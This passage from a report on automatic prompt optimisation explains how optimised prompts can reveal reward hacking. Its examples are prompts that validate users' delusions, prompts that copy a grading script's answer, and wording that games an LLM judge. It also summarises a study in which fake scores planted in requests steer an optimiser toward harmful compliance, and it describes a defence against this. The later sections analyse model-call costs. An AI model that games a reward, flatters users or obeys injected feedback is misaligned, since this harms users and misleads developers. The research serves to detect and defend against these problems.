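Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by using a teacher, a model they had already trained by reinforcement learning on the same task. GEPA's reflection model receives examples of the teacher's responses, so it can try to describe what a high-scoring response looks like instead of discovering this by trial and error. The teacher helped even when they left out its chain of thought, so the method could work with a teacher that writes no reasoning, or none that people can understand.

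When a teacher is used, the optimised prompt also partly explains what reinforcement learning taught the teacher. If the prompt recovers only half of the teacher's improvement, the other half could come from harmless skill or from a hack the prompt doesn't describe. A prompt that shows no reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that the teacher doesn't hack.

One way to make the explanation more reliable is to run the search several times with different random seeds. An instruction that appears in most of the resulting prompts probably reflects the reward, while one that appears only once may be an accident.

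A more ambitious proposal is to compare the teacher's internal activity with that of the prompted model and use interpretability tools to describe the difference. The experimenter would add this description to the prompt, have GEPA improve it, and repeat the process if something still seemed to be missing. Training a model to pass checks by such tools can teach it to evade them, but here the tools would only be used to improve the prompt, so the teacher would not be rewarded for evasion. The tools need access to the models' internals, which rules out closed models.

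A teacher's incidental habits also end up in the prompt. The Targeted Sycophancy prompt tells the model to match an "Expert", apparently the teacher, and covers bold text and section headings in detail. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari say in *PREFPO* that existing optimisers commonly produce long, repetitive prompts, so the problem isn't confined to teachers. Biddulph and Carroll therefore developed an automatic method for removing the parts of a prompt that don't contribute to the reward.

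Shortening a prompt makes a hack easier to spot, but it uses the same flawed reward to decide which parts to keep. In Targeted Sycophancy, it would keep the instruction to validate a believer's delusions, because that earns reward. It could also delete a sensible warning, such as one against talking anyone out of seeing a doctor, if the warning earned nothing. A shortened prompt therefore seems more useful for diagnosing the reward than for giving to real users, for whom sanitising the full version would be safer.

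### Hacks that a reader can miss

An optimised prompt mainly shows what the search had to change. If the target model already hacks with the seed prompt, the optimiser does not have to add an instruction to hack.

This happened in an early version of Word Chain. The original request told the model to explain each phrase's strength "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the model often wrote no criticism at all, even before optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll changed the request to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The model then had to change its behaviour to ignore the weaknesses, and the optimised prompt could reveal that change.

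They conclude that testing a real reward may require starting from a model that doesn't already hack. A developer using a closed model can't train the hacking away first, but can use the same method of writing a seed prompt that suppresses the hack and checking whether the search undoes it. Measuring how often the model hacks with the seed prompt would at least show whether the problem exists.

Sanitisation can also leave something behind. In a few cases, the language model that did the deleting removed the main description of the hack but missed text that caused it indirectly. Biddulph and Carroll give three examples:

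- Sample replies can demonstrate a hack without explaining it.
- Some of the hints in Hinted MMLU look like a computer script that grades the answer. A system prompt that describes the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" makes it copy the script's answer more often.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" tends to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

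In these cases the model hacked less than before sanitisation, but it did not stop. The jargon example is worrying because the instruction sits among the rules on tone, where a reader might take it for a harmless point of style. Biddulph and Carroll think a person could notice such oddities, since each search produces only one prompt to check.

That may be optimistic, because the researchers designed the flaws and knew what to look for, whereas a company checking its own prompt may not know what the flaw in its reward is. Wahi describes a production system in which a language model judged the reasons given for the system's findings. One edit to the prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A reader could easily have approved that edit, because asking for standard terms is normal.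 The problem showed up in the precision figure, which the optimiser wasn't trying to raise.

Strong safety training might also hide a hack, because the reflection model may avoid writing the bad instruction. This didn't happen with Targeted Sycophancy, where GEPA's reflection model wrote very explicit instructions, but it could be more of a problem for hacks that are plainly dangerous.

### When the feedback is corrupted

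The flaws in the reward so far have been the designers' own mistakes, but someone could also tamper with it on purpose. If a company optimises its prompt on customers' requests or buys its scores from an outside service, an attacker who controls the requests or the service could try to steer the search.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested this with TextGrad, an optimiser that revises prompts using written feedback. GPT-4.1 was both the target and the reflection model, and the search started from "You are a helpful assistant." They always instructed the optimiser to make the answers more helpful. Each search ran for 50 steps on harmful requests, and they measured how often the target complied with 300 other harmful requests. They report the highest compliance rate at any step, because a company might stop the search at any point.

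| What the experimenters changed | Harmful answers with the seed prompt | Highest rate during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only, with an ordinary helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful requests, with a score for correctness instead | 8% | 27% |
| A score for *harmfulness* in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 as both models | 1% | 24% |
| Fake scores hidden in the requests | 7% | 30% |
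| Fake scores, with a score for correctness | 8% | 56% |
| Fake scores, with the proposed defence | 7% | 15% |

Harmful requests alone did no damage when the reward was the ordinary helpfulness score. After the first batch, GPT-4.1 rewrote the prompt to tell the model to refuse such requests, although its own instructions mentioned only helpfulness. When the reward was a correctness score, which probably gives less credit for a refusal, the rate rose to 27% even though nobody had tampered with the feedback. So a company's ordinary choice of reward can matter about as much as some attacks.

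Corrupting the feedback had the largest effects, raising the rate of harmful answers by up to 48 percentage points. A second optimiser, Trace, gave nearly the same result as TextGrad when the harmfulness score replaced the real score. GPT-5.1 was more resistant than GPT-4.1 but still quite vulnerable.

The fake scores are the more realistic threat, because the attacker doesn't need access to the reward. They work because the reflection model receives requests and scores together and can treat a score written inside a request as a real one. The attack was weaker when most of the data was ordinary. In another search by Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, only 10% of the requests came from the harmful set, and the rate still rose from 8% to 18%.

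Their defence is to put markers around each request so that the reflection model can distinguish scores written by the user from real ones. This cut the increase from 23 points to 7, and the average helpfulness score returned to the level of the search without fake scores. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the defence doesn't fully solve the problem. It also does nothing against an attacker who controls the real reward, for which they suggest collecting several independent scores and investigating when these disagree.

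They ran each experiment only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Reporting the highest of 50 rates also tends to exaggerate an increase. But the same method showed no increase with harmful requests and clean helpfulness scores, so this bias can't explain a jump to 54%.

The corrupted prompts were easy to recognise, which supports Biddulph and Carroll's argument. One told the model to be helpful "regardless of legal, ethical, or safety considerations", and another included a section on minimising refusals. Privacy rules may stop a company from reading its customers' requests, but its staff can still read the optimised prompt.

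Bad feedback can also make an optimiser delete good instructions. Wahi describes an incident in which corrupted labels led to correct compliance rules being deleted from a prompt. A missing rule leaves nothing suspicious in the final prompt, so a reviewer needs to compare it with the seed prompt and ask why each deleted line was removed.

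## How does the number of model calls grow with the search?

To compare prompts, an optimiser has to run the target model with each one on a set of examples. The number of calls therefore grows with both the number of candidate prompts and the number of examples used to score each one. A search that tries dozens of candidates can take thousands of calls, and users of a closed model pay for each call. Using fewer examples reduces the number of calls, but a score from only a few examples can depend heavily on chance.

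### The parts of the count

If a search scores every candidate in the same way, the number of calls is

candidates × examples per candidate × samples per example × calls per rollout + calls that write candidates.

If the shop tests 20 candidate prompts on 100 emails each, a few reasonable choices can raise the number of model calls sixfold, because the first four factors multiply.

| What the shop does | Calls for scoring |
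|---|---|
| Gets one label per email | 2,000 |
| Gets two labels per email, to average out randomness | 4,000 |
| Also has the model draft a reply after each label | 8,000 |
| Also has a language model judge each reply | 12,000 |

Writing the candidates adds only about 20 calls in each case.

The number of model calls can be several times the number of rollouts. The system Agrawal and colleagues used for HoVer has two prompts for writing search queries and two for summarising documents, so one rollout can take four calls. GEPA's 7,051 rollouts on that task therefore took up to about 28,000 calls to the target model.

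Published counts also use different units. *No Loss, No Gain* reports at most 80 prompt evaluations for its optimiser, GRACE, and about 300 for the methods it was compared with. Each evaluation covers a whole set of examples, so 80 evaluations on 100 examples would take 8,000 calls. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts each run of the target model on one example and leaves out the calls that write candidate prompts.

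Leaving out the calls that write prompts makes little difference to the count. GEPA made between 17 and 92 calls to its reflection model per run, which for Qwen3 8B was at most 5% of the number of rollouts. Leaving these calls out can make more difference to the total cost, because they process more tokens and have a higher price per call (*No Loss, No Gain*, 2025).

### How fast does the number of candidates grow?

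Each token added to a prompt multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary, which is 50,257 for GPT-2. Practical optimisers avoid testing them all by trying only changes to prompts they already have. The table compares several kinds of search, with 100 examples per candidate prompt and one call per example.

| Search | Candidates | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Every five-token prompt | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
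| Every change to one token of a five-token prompt | 251,280 | 25 million |
| Full tree: eight revisions of every prompt, five rounds (final round only) | 32,768 | 3.3 million |
| Beam search: eight revisions of the best four prompts, five rounds | up to 160 | 16,000 |
| Greedy search: eight revisions of the best prompt, five rounds | 40 | 4,000 |

Even the one-token search takes too many model calls for most purposes, and it would have to start again after each accepted change. A language model helps because it can generate eight sensible revisions instead of 250,000 mostly useless ones.

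The full tree and the beam start the same way, but the tree grows much faster. A sixth round would multiply the tree's final candidates by eight, to 262,144, but would add only 32 candidates to the beam. The beam grows slowly because it keeps only four prompts after each round, so it will miss the best final prompt if that prompt descends from one discarded in the second round.

Some optimisers use a small test for most candidates and occasionally run a larger one. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) lists the settings that determine the number of calls in DSPy, a programming library that includes MIPROv2: the number of candidates, the number of trials, the minibatch size in each trial, the number of trials between full validations, and the size of the validation set. Suppose the shop runs 40 trials on 25 emails each, with a full validation on 200 emails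 after every ten trials. The trials take 1,000 calls and the four validations take 800.

More calls don't necessarily improve results much. In that experiment, where the task was to extract facts from text as triples (such as a person, "born in" and a city), scores levelled off after relatively few calls. The standard deviation of the F1 score was only about 2% of its average when the number of candidates and trials varied, and about 4% when the size of the validation set varied.

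### Counting calls for a trained prompter

A trained prompter doesn't search a tree, so its count depends on the length of training:

steps × prompts per step × examples per prompt.

Deng and colleagues trained RLPrompt on film reviews for 12,000 steps with 16 prompts per step, and scored each prompt on all 32 training examples. That makes 192,000 prompts (some of them probably repeats) and about 6.1 million review classifications. The same schedule would take 43 million classifications on a dataset with 14 categories and 224 training examples.

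These numbers were manageable because the target model was small. With RoBERTa-large, a training run typically took about four hours on a single consumer graphics card. Through an interface limited to ten calls a second, 6.1 million calls would take a week.

Deng and colleagues used 6,000 training steps for two-token prompts and 12,000 for five-token prompts, so the number of steps doubled while the number of possible prompts rose by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. Training steps can grow this slowly because what the policy learns from one prompt changes the probabilities of many others. But Deng and colleagues chose these training lengths, which may be more or less than the policy needed.

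Style transfer used fewer examples per step but required several outputs from the target model for each pair of sentence and prompt. Each step tried four prompts on each of two sentences, which makes 96,000 pairs over 12,000 steps. In the final tests, the target model generated 32 versions of every sentence, and the one with the highest reward was kept. Anyone who used the prompt this way would still have to pay for 32 outputs per sentence after the search had finished.

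Newer prompters can need far fewer calls. *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes HiLight, which trains a small model to mark the important passages in each input without changing the wording. The paper compares HiLight with several prompt optimisers on a recommendation task, where the target model ranked beauty products by how likely an Amazon customer was to choose each one next. One of these optimisers, BFRS, searches for good worked examples.

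| Method | Target-model calls during optimisation | Right product in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written instruction | 0 | 2.26% |
| HiLight | 12,000 | 2.88% |
| MIPROv2 | 24,000 | 2.73% |
| OPRO | 30,000 | 2.33% |
| APE | 60,000 | 2.39% |
| BFRS | 60,000 | 2.36% |
| PRL | 120,000 | 2.69% |

PRL and HiLight both use reinforcement learning, but PRL made ten times as many calls. The methods that made more calls didn't generally do better, so the call count is a poor guide to quality when the methods differ this much. The comparison isn't neutral, since HiLight is the experimenters' own method. HiLight also has to run its small model on every input after training, which a fixed prompt doesn't require.

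### Why not use fewer examples?

Testing each candidate on ten examples instead of 100 would cut the scoring calls by 90%, but it would make the scores much noisier.

The standard error of an average score is the typical size of its error due to chance. It equals σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores on single examples and m is the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. For a prompt that is right 70% of the time, σ is 0.46, and the standard error is about 15 percentage points with ten examples and 4.6 with 100.

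Suppose the seed prompt is 70% accurate and a candidate is 75% accurate, and the optimiser tests them on separate sets of examples. At the usual 95% confidence level, it would call the difference real only if the measured gap were at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an even chance of reaching that threshold, each prompt needs

1.96² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 610 examples.

Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes about 1,250 examples per prompt. The number needed depends strongly on the size of the improvement. For a 50% chance of detection, telling 70% from 80% takes about 140 examples per prompt, but telling 70% from 71% takes about 16,000. Many of the gains in published comparisons are only a few points.

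Comparing two prompts takes fewer examples if both are tested on the same ones. Many examples are easy or hard for both prompts, and these add no noise to a paired test, because its result depends only on the examples that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. The number of examples needed to detect a five-point gain therefore depends on how many answers the edit changes.

| Wrong answers the edit corrects | Right answers it spoils | Examples needed |
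|---|---|---|
| 22.5% of all examples | 17.5% | 610 |
| 10% | 5% | 230 |
| 6% | 1% | 100 |

In the first row, the answers to the two prompts are unrelated, so pairing brings no benefit. In the last row, the edit changes few answers, and nearly all the changes are improvements. A small, targeted edit can therefore take far fewer calls to test than a complete rewrite with the same average gain. The optimiser can also reuse the old prompt's scores, so only the new prompt needs calls.

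A search with many candidates needs more examples for each one, because there are more chances that a candidate will score well by luck. A standard correction divides the permitted error rate, here 5%, by the number of candidates. In the middle row of the table, this raises the number of examples needed per candidate from about 230 to 540 for twenty candidates and 710 for a hundred. The total number of calls grows much faster, from about 450 for testing one candidate against the seed prompt to more than 11,000 for testing twenty.

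Repeating the same examples usually gives a less precise estimate than using more examples. Suppose half the shop's emails are easy, with a 90% chance of a correct label, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. One label for each of 100 emails gives a standard error of 4.6 points. Five labels for each of 20 emails also produce 100 labels, but the standard error is 6.1 points because a smaller sample is more likely to contain too many easy or hard emails. Repetition makes more sense when few examples are available, as with AIME's 30 problems.

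### More examples or more rounds?

Few optimisers come close to these numbers. They don't need to prove each improvement to the standard of a scientific paper, because they can accept some useless edits if they also accept enough good ones. With a fixed budget, each extra example used to test a candidate leaves fewer calls for trying others.

Liu and colleagues' optimiser, BudgetAPO, makes this trade-off explicit. It first runs the seed prompt on 16 examples to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the scores. It then chooses a number of examples, s, between 10 and 30, aiming for a standard error of about 10 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, σ averaged 0.48 and s came to about 23. On a task where scores varied less, σ averaged 0.23 and BudgetAPO used the minimum of 10 examples.

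With a budget of B calls and k candidates per round, the number of rounds is

(B − 16 − s) / (k × s), rounded down.

For 250 calls and two candidates per round, this gives 11 rounds with 10 examples but only four with 25.

With a standard error of 10 points, a search can't reliably detect a five-point gain. BudgetAPO reduces the problem by testing every candidate on the same examples, which Liu and colleagues estimate adds 1.4 points to the final score. Across seven tasks and five target models, its prompts averaged 63.5%, compared with 59.0% for the seed prompt. But with so few examples, a search can still return a bad prompt. Of the 91 runs that returned a new prompt, 13% produced one that scored more than a point below the seed.

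### Where GEPA spends its rollouts

GEPA runs a new prompt on the whole validation set only if it beats its parent on a minibatch. Without merging, the total number of rollouts is

V × (1 + A) + 2 × b × I,

where V is the number of validation examples, A the number of accepted prompts, b the minibatch size and I the number of iterations. The 1 is for validating the seed prompt.

Suppose there are 300 validation examples, minibatches of three, 100 iterations and 20 acceptances.

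| Part of the search | Rollouts |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt on the validation set | 300 |
| Parents and new prompts on minibatches | 600 |
| Accepted prompts on the validation set | 6,000 |
| Total | 6,900 |

Validation takes 6,300 of the 6,900 rollouts, or 91%. Without the minibatch test, the search would evaluate all 100 new prompts on the validation set, and the total would exceed 30,000 rollouts.

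This example is close to a real run. On HotpotQA, with 300 validation examples and Qwen3 8B as the target, GEPA used 6,871 rollouts and 64 reflection calls. If each reflection call produced one candidate, the formula implies that GEPA accepted about 21 of the 64 candidates.

Each acceptance takes as many model calls as 50 minibatch comparisons, so accepting a useless prompt wastes many calls. A larger minibatch would not prevent this by itself, because ties become rarer and an equally good prompt passes more often. If both prompts have a 50% chance of getting each example right, the new one passes 41% of the time with ten examples, up from 34% with three. A larger minibatch is better at rejecting clearly worse prompts, but keeping out equally good ones requires the new prompt to win by some margin.

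The first validation also sets a minimum budget. When Liu and colleagues limited every method to 250 calls, GEPA returned the seed prompt unchanged in 86% of runs, and its average gain was less than a point. These results are mainly due to the budget, since a GEPA run with 300 validation examples would use up all 250 calls before proposing a new prompt.

### How much cheaper is GEPA than reinforcement learning?

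Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. They ran GRPO for 500 training steps, with four questions per step and 12 attempts per question, for a total of 24,000 rollouts. GEPA's total rollout budgets with Qwen3 8B were much smaller.

| Task | GEPA's rollouts | GRPO's rollouts divided by GEPA's |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 7,051 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 6,871 | 3.5 |
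| IFBench | 3,593 | 6.7 |
| PUPA | 2,426 | 9.9 |
| AIME | 1,839 | 13.1 |
| LiveBench-Math | 1,839 | 13.1 |

None of the ratios in the table is near 35. That figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. The remaining 2,900 rollouts produced nothing better, but nobody running the search could have known that in advance, so the ratios in the table are more realistic for planning a budget.

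The table is unfair to GEPA in one respect, because GEPA's totals include validation while GRPO's 24,000 rollouts cover only training. Agrawal and colleagues also validated the GRPO model every 20 steps, which would add up to 7,500 rollouts on the tasks with 300 validation examples.

The totals also don't show how many rollouts GEPA needs. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA about as many rollouts as MIPROv2, which used up to 6,926 on a task, to make the comparison fair. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score after 243 to 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task.

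GEPA needed between 79 and 737 rollouts on training examples to find its best prompts. On one task, six were enough to match GRPO's best validation score, which is the number used in a single iteration with minibatches of three. A reflection model can therefore learn a lot from a few detailed failures, but these counts understate the model calls a search requires because they leave out the validation rollouts GEPA uses to choose which prompt to return.

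### Formulas for six optimisers

Kulin and colleagues, who developed SAPO, give formulas for the number of model calls that it and other methods make per round, shown in the table. K is the number of candidates, N the number of training examples and V the number of validation examples, while d, r and g are the numbers of calls needed to diagnose problems, reflect on them and generate prompts. The last column uses Kulin and colleagues' settings of K = 5, N = 150 and V = 100, and assumes that d, r and g are each 1.

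| Method | Calls per round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPRO | K × V + K × g | 505 |
| EvoPrompt | K × V + K × g | 505 |
| SAPO | N + K × V + d + g | 652 |
| StraGO | K × N + K × V + d + K × g | 1,256 |
| GEPA | K × N + K × V + d + r + K × g | 1,257 |
| "APO" | K × N + K × V + d + r + K × g | 1,257 |

The optimiser StraGO aims to fix errors without spoiling answers that were already right. "APO" probably means ProTeGi, which Agrawal and colleagues also call APO. It is unlikely to mean APE, the method in Kulin and colleagues' experiments, because APE doesn't diagnose errors.

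In every formula, the terms for examples are far larger than the others. SAPO makes fewer calls than the last three methods mainly because it runs only the current prompt on the training examples, while their formulas count runs of all five candidates. OPRO and EvoPrompt have even lower counts because their formulas include no training examples.

The formula for GEPA doesn't match GEPA's algorithm, because it counts the full training and validation sets for every candidate, while GEPA validates only candidates that pass the minibatch test. With minibatches of three, five candidates take 30 rollouts and five reflection calls, plus 100 rollouts for each candidate accepted. The total is 135 calls if GEPA accepts one candidate and 535 if it accepts all five, which is still less than half of what the formula gives.

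By Kulin and colleagues' formulas, SAPO needs about half as many calls as GEPA for the same number of candidates. But by GEPA's algorithm, SAPO needs nearly five times as many calls as GEPA if one candidate in five passes, and somewhat more even if they all pass. Kulin and colleagues don't give measured counts, so some of SAPO's higher accuracy in their tests could have come from making more calls.

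## How can the cost be reduced, and what does a run cost in total?

Most of a search's model calls go to testing candidate prompts, many of which are poor. An optimiser can save calls by dropping weak candidates early, validating only some candidates, or searching on a cheaper model. But the search is only part of the total cost, because a longer prompt makes every later query more expensive.

### Dropping weak candidates early

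Successive halving tests all the candidates on a few examples, drops the worse half, and tests the rest on twice as many. The shop might start by testing 64 candidates on ten emails each.

| Round | Candidates | Emails each | Calls | Calls if earlier scores are reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 10 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 640 | 320 |
| 3 | 16 | 40 | 640 | 320 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
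| 5 | 4 | 160 | 640 | 320 |
| 6 | 2 | 320 | 640 | 320 |
| Total | | | 3,840 | 2,240 |

Testing all 64 candidates on 320 emails would take 20,480 calls, so halving saves 81% of them. The last column applies if each round keeps the previous round's emails and adds new ones.

The search can lose a good candidate that does badly on its first few examples. Suppose one prompt is right 80% of the time and the other 63 are each right 70% of the time. If the results are independent and the optimiser breaks ties at random, it drops the best prompt in the first round about 23% of the time. If that prompt survives, the risk is about 15% in the second round and keeps falling as later rounds use more examples. *GAAPO* (2025), which describes an evolutionary optimiser that offers halving as an option, warns of the same risk.

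*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) traces the early elimination of weak candidates to "racing" algorithms from 1994 and notes that TRIPLE, a method from 2024, applied halving to a fixed pool of prompts. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* also tested a gentler rule that drops one candidate at a time. *CRAFT* (2026) describes lenient pruning, so that a moderately weak prompt can recover in a later round. The method in *Hyperband-based Bayesian Optimization for Black-box Prompt Selection* (2024) runs several eliminations, some of which start with fewer prompts and more examples. It chooses its final prompt only from those it has tested on the whole validation set.

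Another approach is to make extra calls only when the choice is close. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) tests four candidates on the same 50 examples, then runs up to two more batches of 50 on the leader and its closest rival. This takes at most 300 candidate runs, compared with 1,000 for testing all four on the full set of 250. The winner replaces the current prompt only if it is ahead by more than one point.

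### Choosing the prompt and the number of answers together

Some applications sample several answers to each query, then either choose the most common one (majority voting) or use a scoring program to pick the best (best-of-N sampling). *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) shows that the best prompt can depend on how many answers the application samples. It gives an example with two queries and two prompts.

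| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, query 1 | 40% | 62% |
| One answer, query 2 | 90% | 62% |
| One answer, average | 65% | 62% |
| Majority of ten, query 1 | 27% | 77% |
| Majority of ten, query 2 | nearly 100% | 77% |
| Majority of ten, average | 63% | 77% |

Voting raises success rates that are above 50% and lowers those below it. An optimiser that tested single answers would therefore choose prompt 1, although prompt 2 is much better with voting. (The example assumes that the wrong answers agree with each other. If they were all different, a right answer with 40% of the votes would usually win.)

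Mahmud and colleagues' algorithm, PSST (Prompt Scaling via Sequential Trimming), treats every combination of a prompt and a number of answers as a separate option. With 25 prompts and up to 32 answers, there are 800 options, and PSST removes about half of those remaining in each of ten rounds. In each round, it samples every surviving prompt only at the largest number of answers still under consideration. A batch of 32 answers can be split into two groups of 16 or four groups of eight, so it also tests smaller numbers. Testing each number from 1 to 32 separately would take 528 answers per prompt.

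PSST also picks a separate winner for each type of user, such as one with a small budget or one who cares more about harmlessness than helpfulness. This needs no extra calls because PSST can rescore the same answers with different weights.

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the chance that PSST finds the best option for every type of user is at least

1 − 3 × C × R × exp(−T / (H × R)),

where T is the total number of answers sampled, C the number of user types, R the number of rounds and H the difficulty of the problem. H grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best option and the next best, so halving the gap makes the search four times as expensive.

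The guarantee is too loose for planning a budget. With 25 prompts, three user types, a best option that uses 16 answers, and a gap of 0.1, a 95% guarantee would require about nine million answers. In the experiments, Mahmud and colleagues found good options with as few as 5,000.

The tests of PSST covered two simulated tasks and four real ones, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B in place of a closed model. Choosing the prompt and the number of answers together gave up to 25% more reward, after subtracting costs, than choosing them one after the other. It gave up to 50% more than optimising only the prompt, but that comparison included a method that always used a single answer, so part of the gain comes from sampling more answers. All the prompts came from a fixed pool written in advance by another model.

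A shortcut saves more calls but can systematically discard good prompts. It uses a fifth of the budget to test every prompt with single answers, then runs PSST on the best few. This often helped when the budget was small, but keeping only one prompt worked poorly on most tasks, because some prompts that looked weak with one answer were the best with many. Testing on more examples wouldn't fix this, since the first test would still measure how well a prompt does with only one answer.

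### Proposing many prompts and validating few

GEPA uses most of its budget on full validation runs. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng remove validation from the search loop and validate only some of the prompts after the search ends.

The first stage builds a pool of 100 prompts using only training examples. In each batch, the optimiser runs up to five parent prompts on 15 examples each. It draws five groups of three from each parent's answers, and the model writes one revision of the parent per group. A revision enters the pool if it beats its parent's saved score on the same three examples, and it can then become a parent. In the second stage, the optimiser runs 20 of the 100 prompts on the full validation set and returns the best.

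As in GEPA, each revision takes six target-model calls on average, three for the parent's answers and three for the revision's. The saving comes from running fewer validations. With 300 validation examples, 20 validations take 6,000 calls, while the 30 validations that Zhou and Cheng allowed GEPA take 9,000. Validating the whole pool would take 30,000 calls.

If the optimiser validates only the seed prompt and 19 of the other 99, chosen at random, it has a 19% chance of including the best of those 99. But it has an 89% chance of including at least one of the best ten, which may be nearly as good. Zhou and Cheng also tried a small neural network that predicts which prompts will score well and favours ones unlike those already tested. The table shows average test scores over five tasks.

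| Method | Full validations | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | none | 19.4 | 41.4 |
| GEPA | 30 | 21.3 | 43.0 |
| Random choice from the pool | 20 | 22.0 | 45.2 |
| Network's choice from the pool | 20 | 22.8 | 45.7 |

Both versions scored higher than GEPA with a third fewer validation calls. The network beat random choice in five of the ten comparisons and lost the other five, so there is little evidence that it is worth using. However, random choice scored below the seed prompt in two of the ten cases, while the network never did.

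The saving in time was smaller. When both methods ran 20 full validations, the new method took about 26 hours in total over the ten cases, and GEPA took about 32. One task accounted for more than half of the difference. Zhou and Cheng didn't give the methods equal total budgets or test any closed models.

### Searching on a cheaper model

A developer can also search for a prompt on a cheap model, then use it on an expensive one. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on the small open model Qwen3 8B and used the resulting prompts unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score over six tasks by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 when GEPA ran directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 gained only 5.64 points, even though it also ran directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

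The transferred prompts kept 74% of the gain, but half of their improvement came from HotpotQA, where scores depend heavily on the format of the answer. On the other five tasks, they kept about 62%. On HoVer, they did slightly better than the prompts tuned directly.

In an early example of this pattern, Deng and colleagues found that RLPrompt's prompts usually kept working when moved from a smaller model to a larger one, but did worse in the other direction. Lesort and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in earlier work, but 16 of the 49 transfers in their own chess experiment lowered accuracy.

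Other recent tests are less encouraging. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points in transfers among 11 models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, and about 90% of the individual answers stayed the same. In *APO-DD* (2026), which tests separating mixed-up conversations, some prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the seed prompt. In *No Loss, No Gain*, prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and a few reduced performance.

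A prompt probably transfers best between models when it contains facts about the task, such as which documents to look for, rather than corrections for one model's tendencies. To check whether a prompt transfers, a developer can search on the cheap model and then compare the best few prompts with the seed prompt on the expensive one. Testing five prompts on 200 examples takes 1,000 calls, far fewer than most full searches.

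The saving also has to be worth the lost accuracy. Running GEPA directly on GPT-4.1 Mini cost $86 for all six tasks, or about $14 per task. Few businesses would give up three points of accuracy to save $14, so transfer makes more sense when the target model is much more expensive.

### What one search costs

Mombaerts, Taws and colleagues (2026) report unusually complete costs in *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution*. They used a search like GEPA's to write advice for forecasting currencies, commodity prices and weekly Google searches. Llama-3.3-70B made the forecasts from past values and news reports. Claude Opus 5 read the results and rewrote the advice, which could be up to about 1,000 words.

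An accepted revision cost about $2 in model calls, and a whole campaign, including the final evaluation, cost $50 to $100. Each campaign made 9 to 14 revisions. Even if the search had accepted all of them, they would have cost under $30, so much of the money must have gone on rejected revisions and evaluation.

With the advice, Llama's error score fell from 1.043 to 0.776, compared with 0.898 for the best of three specialised forecasting models. The same advice reduced Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.043 to 0.807, which was not significantly worse than Llama's.

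Nearly all of the improvement came from the first revision. Later revisions at best equalled it on a monitoring set that the search never used. Stopping early could therefore save most of the cost of revising, but the first attempt wasn't usually the best. Trying several first revisions and testing them carefully makes more sense than building a long chain from one. Mombaerts and colleagues suspect that 1,000 words of advice can hold only a limited amount of useful content, because a version that could also include formulas and code kept improving for longer.

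Gains were also two to three times larger on the data the search had used to choose between prompts than on the monitoring set. A developer who sees a six-point gain on the data used for selection should expect perhaps two or three points in practice. All of these results come from one family of forecasting tasks, so the early plateau and the size of the exaggeration may not apply to other tasks.

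### The cost of using the prompt

After the search, the developer pays for the optimised prompt with every query. Lu and colleagues optimised prompts for GPT-5 on four programming tasks and recorded the lengths of the resulting prompts. They compared HERO, which learns from running the generated programs, with methods including SkillOpt, which optimises reusable written instructions. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

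| Method | Accuracy | Final prompt (tokens) | Tokens per call during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 56.5% | | |
| HERO | 64.1% | 1,949 | 2,790 |
| SkillOpt | 62.3% | 2,021 | 2,870 |
| GEPA | 60.9% | 2,003 | 2,470 |
| MIPROv2 | 60.4% | 2,704 | 3,470 |
| ACE | 60.3% | 35,881 | 31,890 |

ACE's prompts were 18 times as long as HERO's and produced less accurate results. At an assumed price of $1 per million input tokens, sending the prompt with each of a million queries would cost about $1,900 for HERO and $35,900 for ACE, not counting the queries themselves. Many providers charge less for prompt text that they have recently processed, which would reduce both figures.

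The searches had budgets of 3,600 to 5,400 rollouts. If each rollout took one call, HERO's average search used about 12.6 million tokens. Sending its final prompt with 6,500 queries would use as many, although the search total includes output tokens, which usually cost more. For a busy application, shortening the prompt can therefore save more money than shortening the search.

The prompt also affects the length of the answers. Liu and colleagues found that answers averaged 146 words with BudgetAPO's prompts and 156 to 190 with those of other optimisers. An instruction to reason step by step can add much more to the cost by lengthening the answers than by lengthening the prompt.

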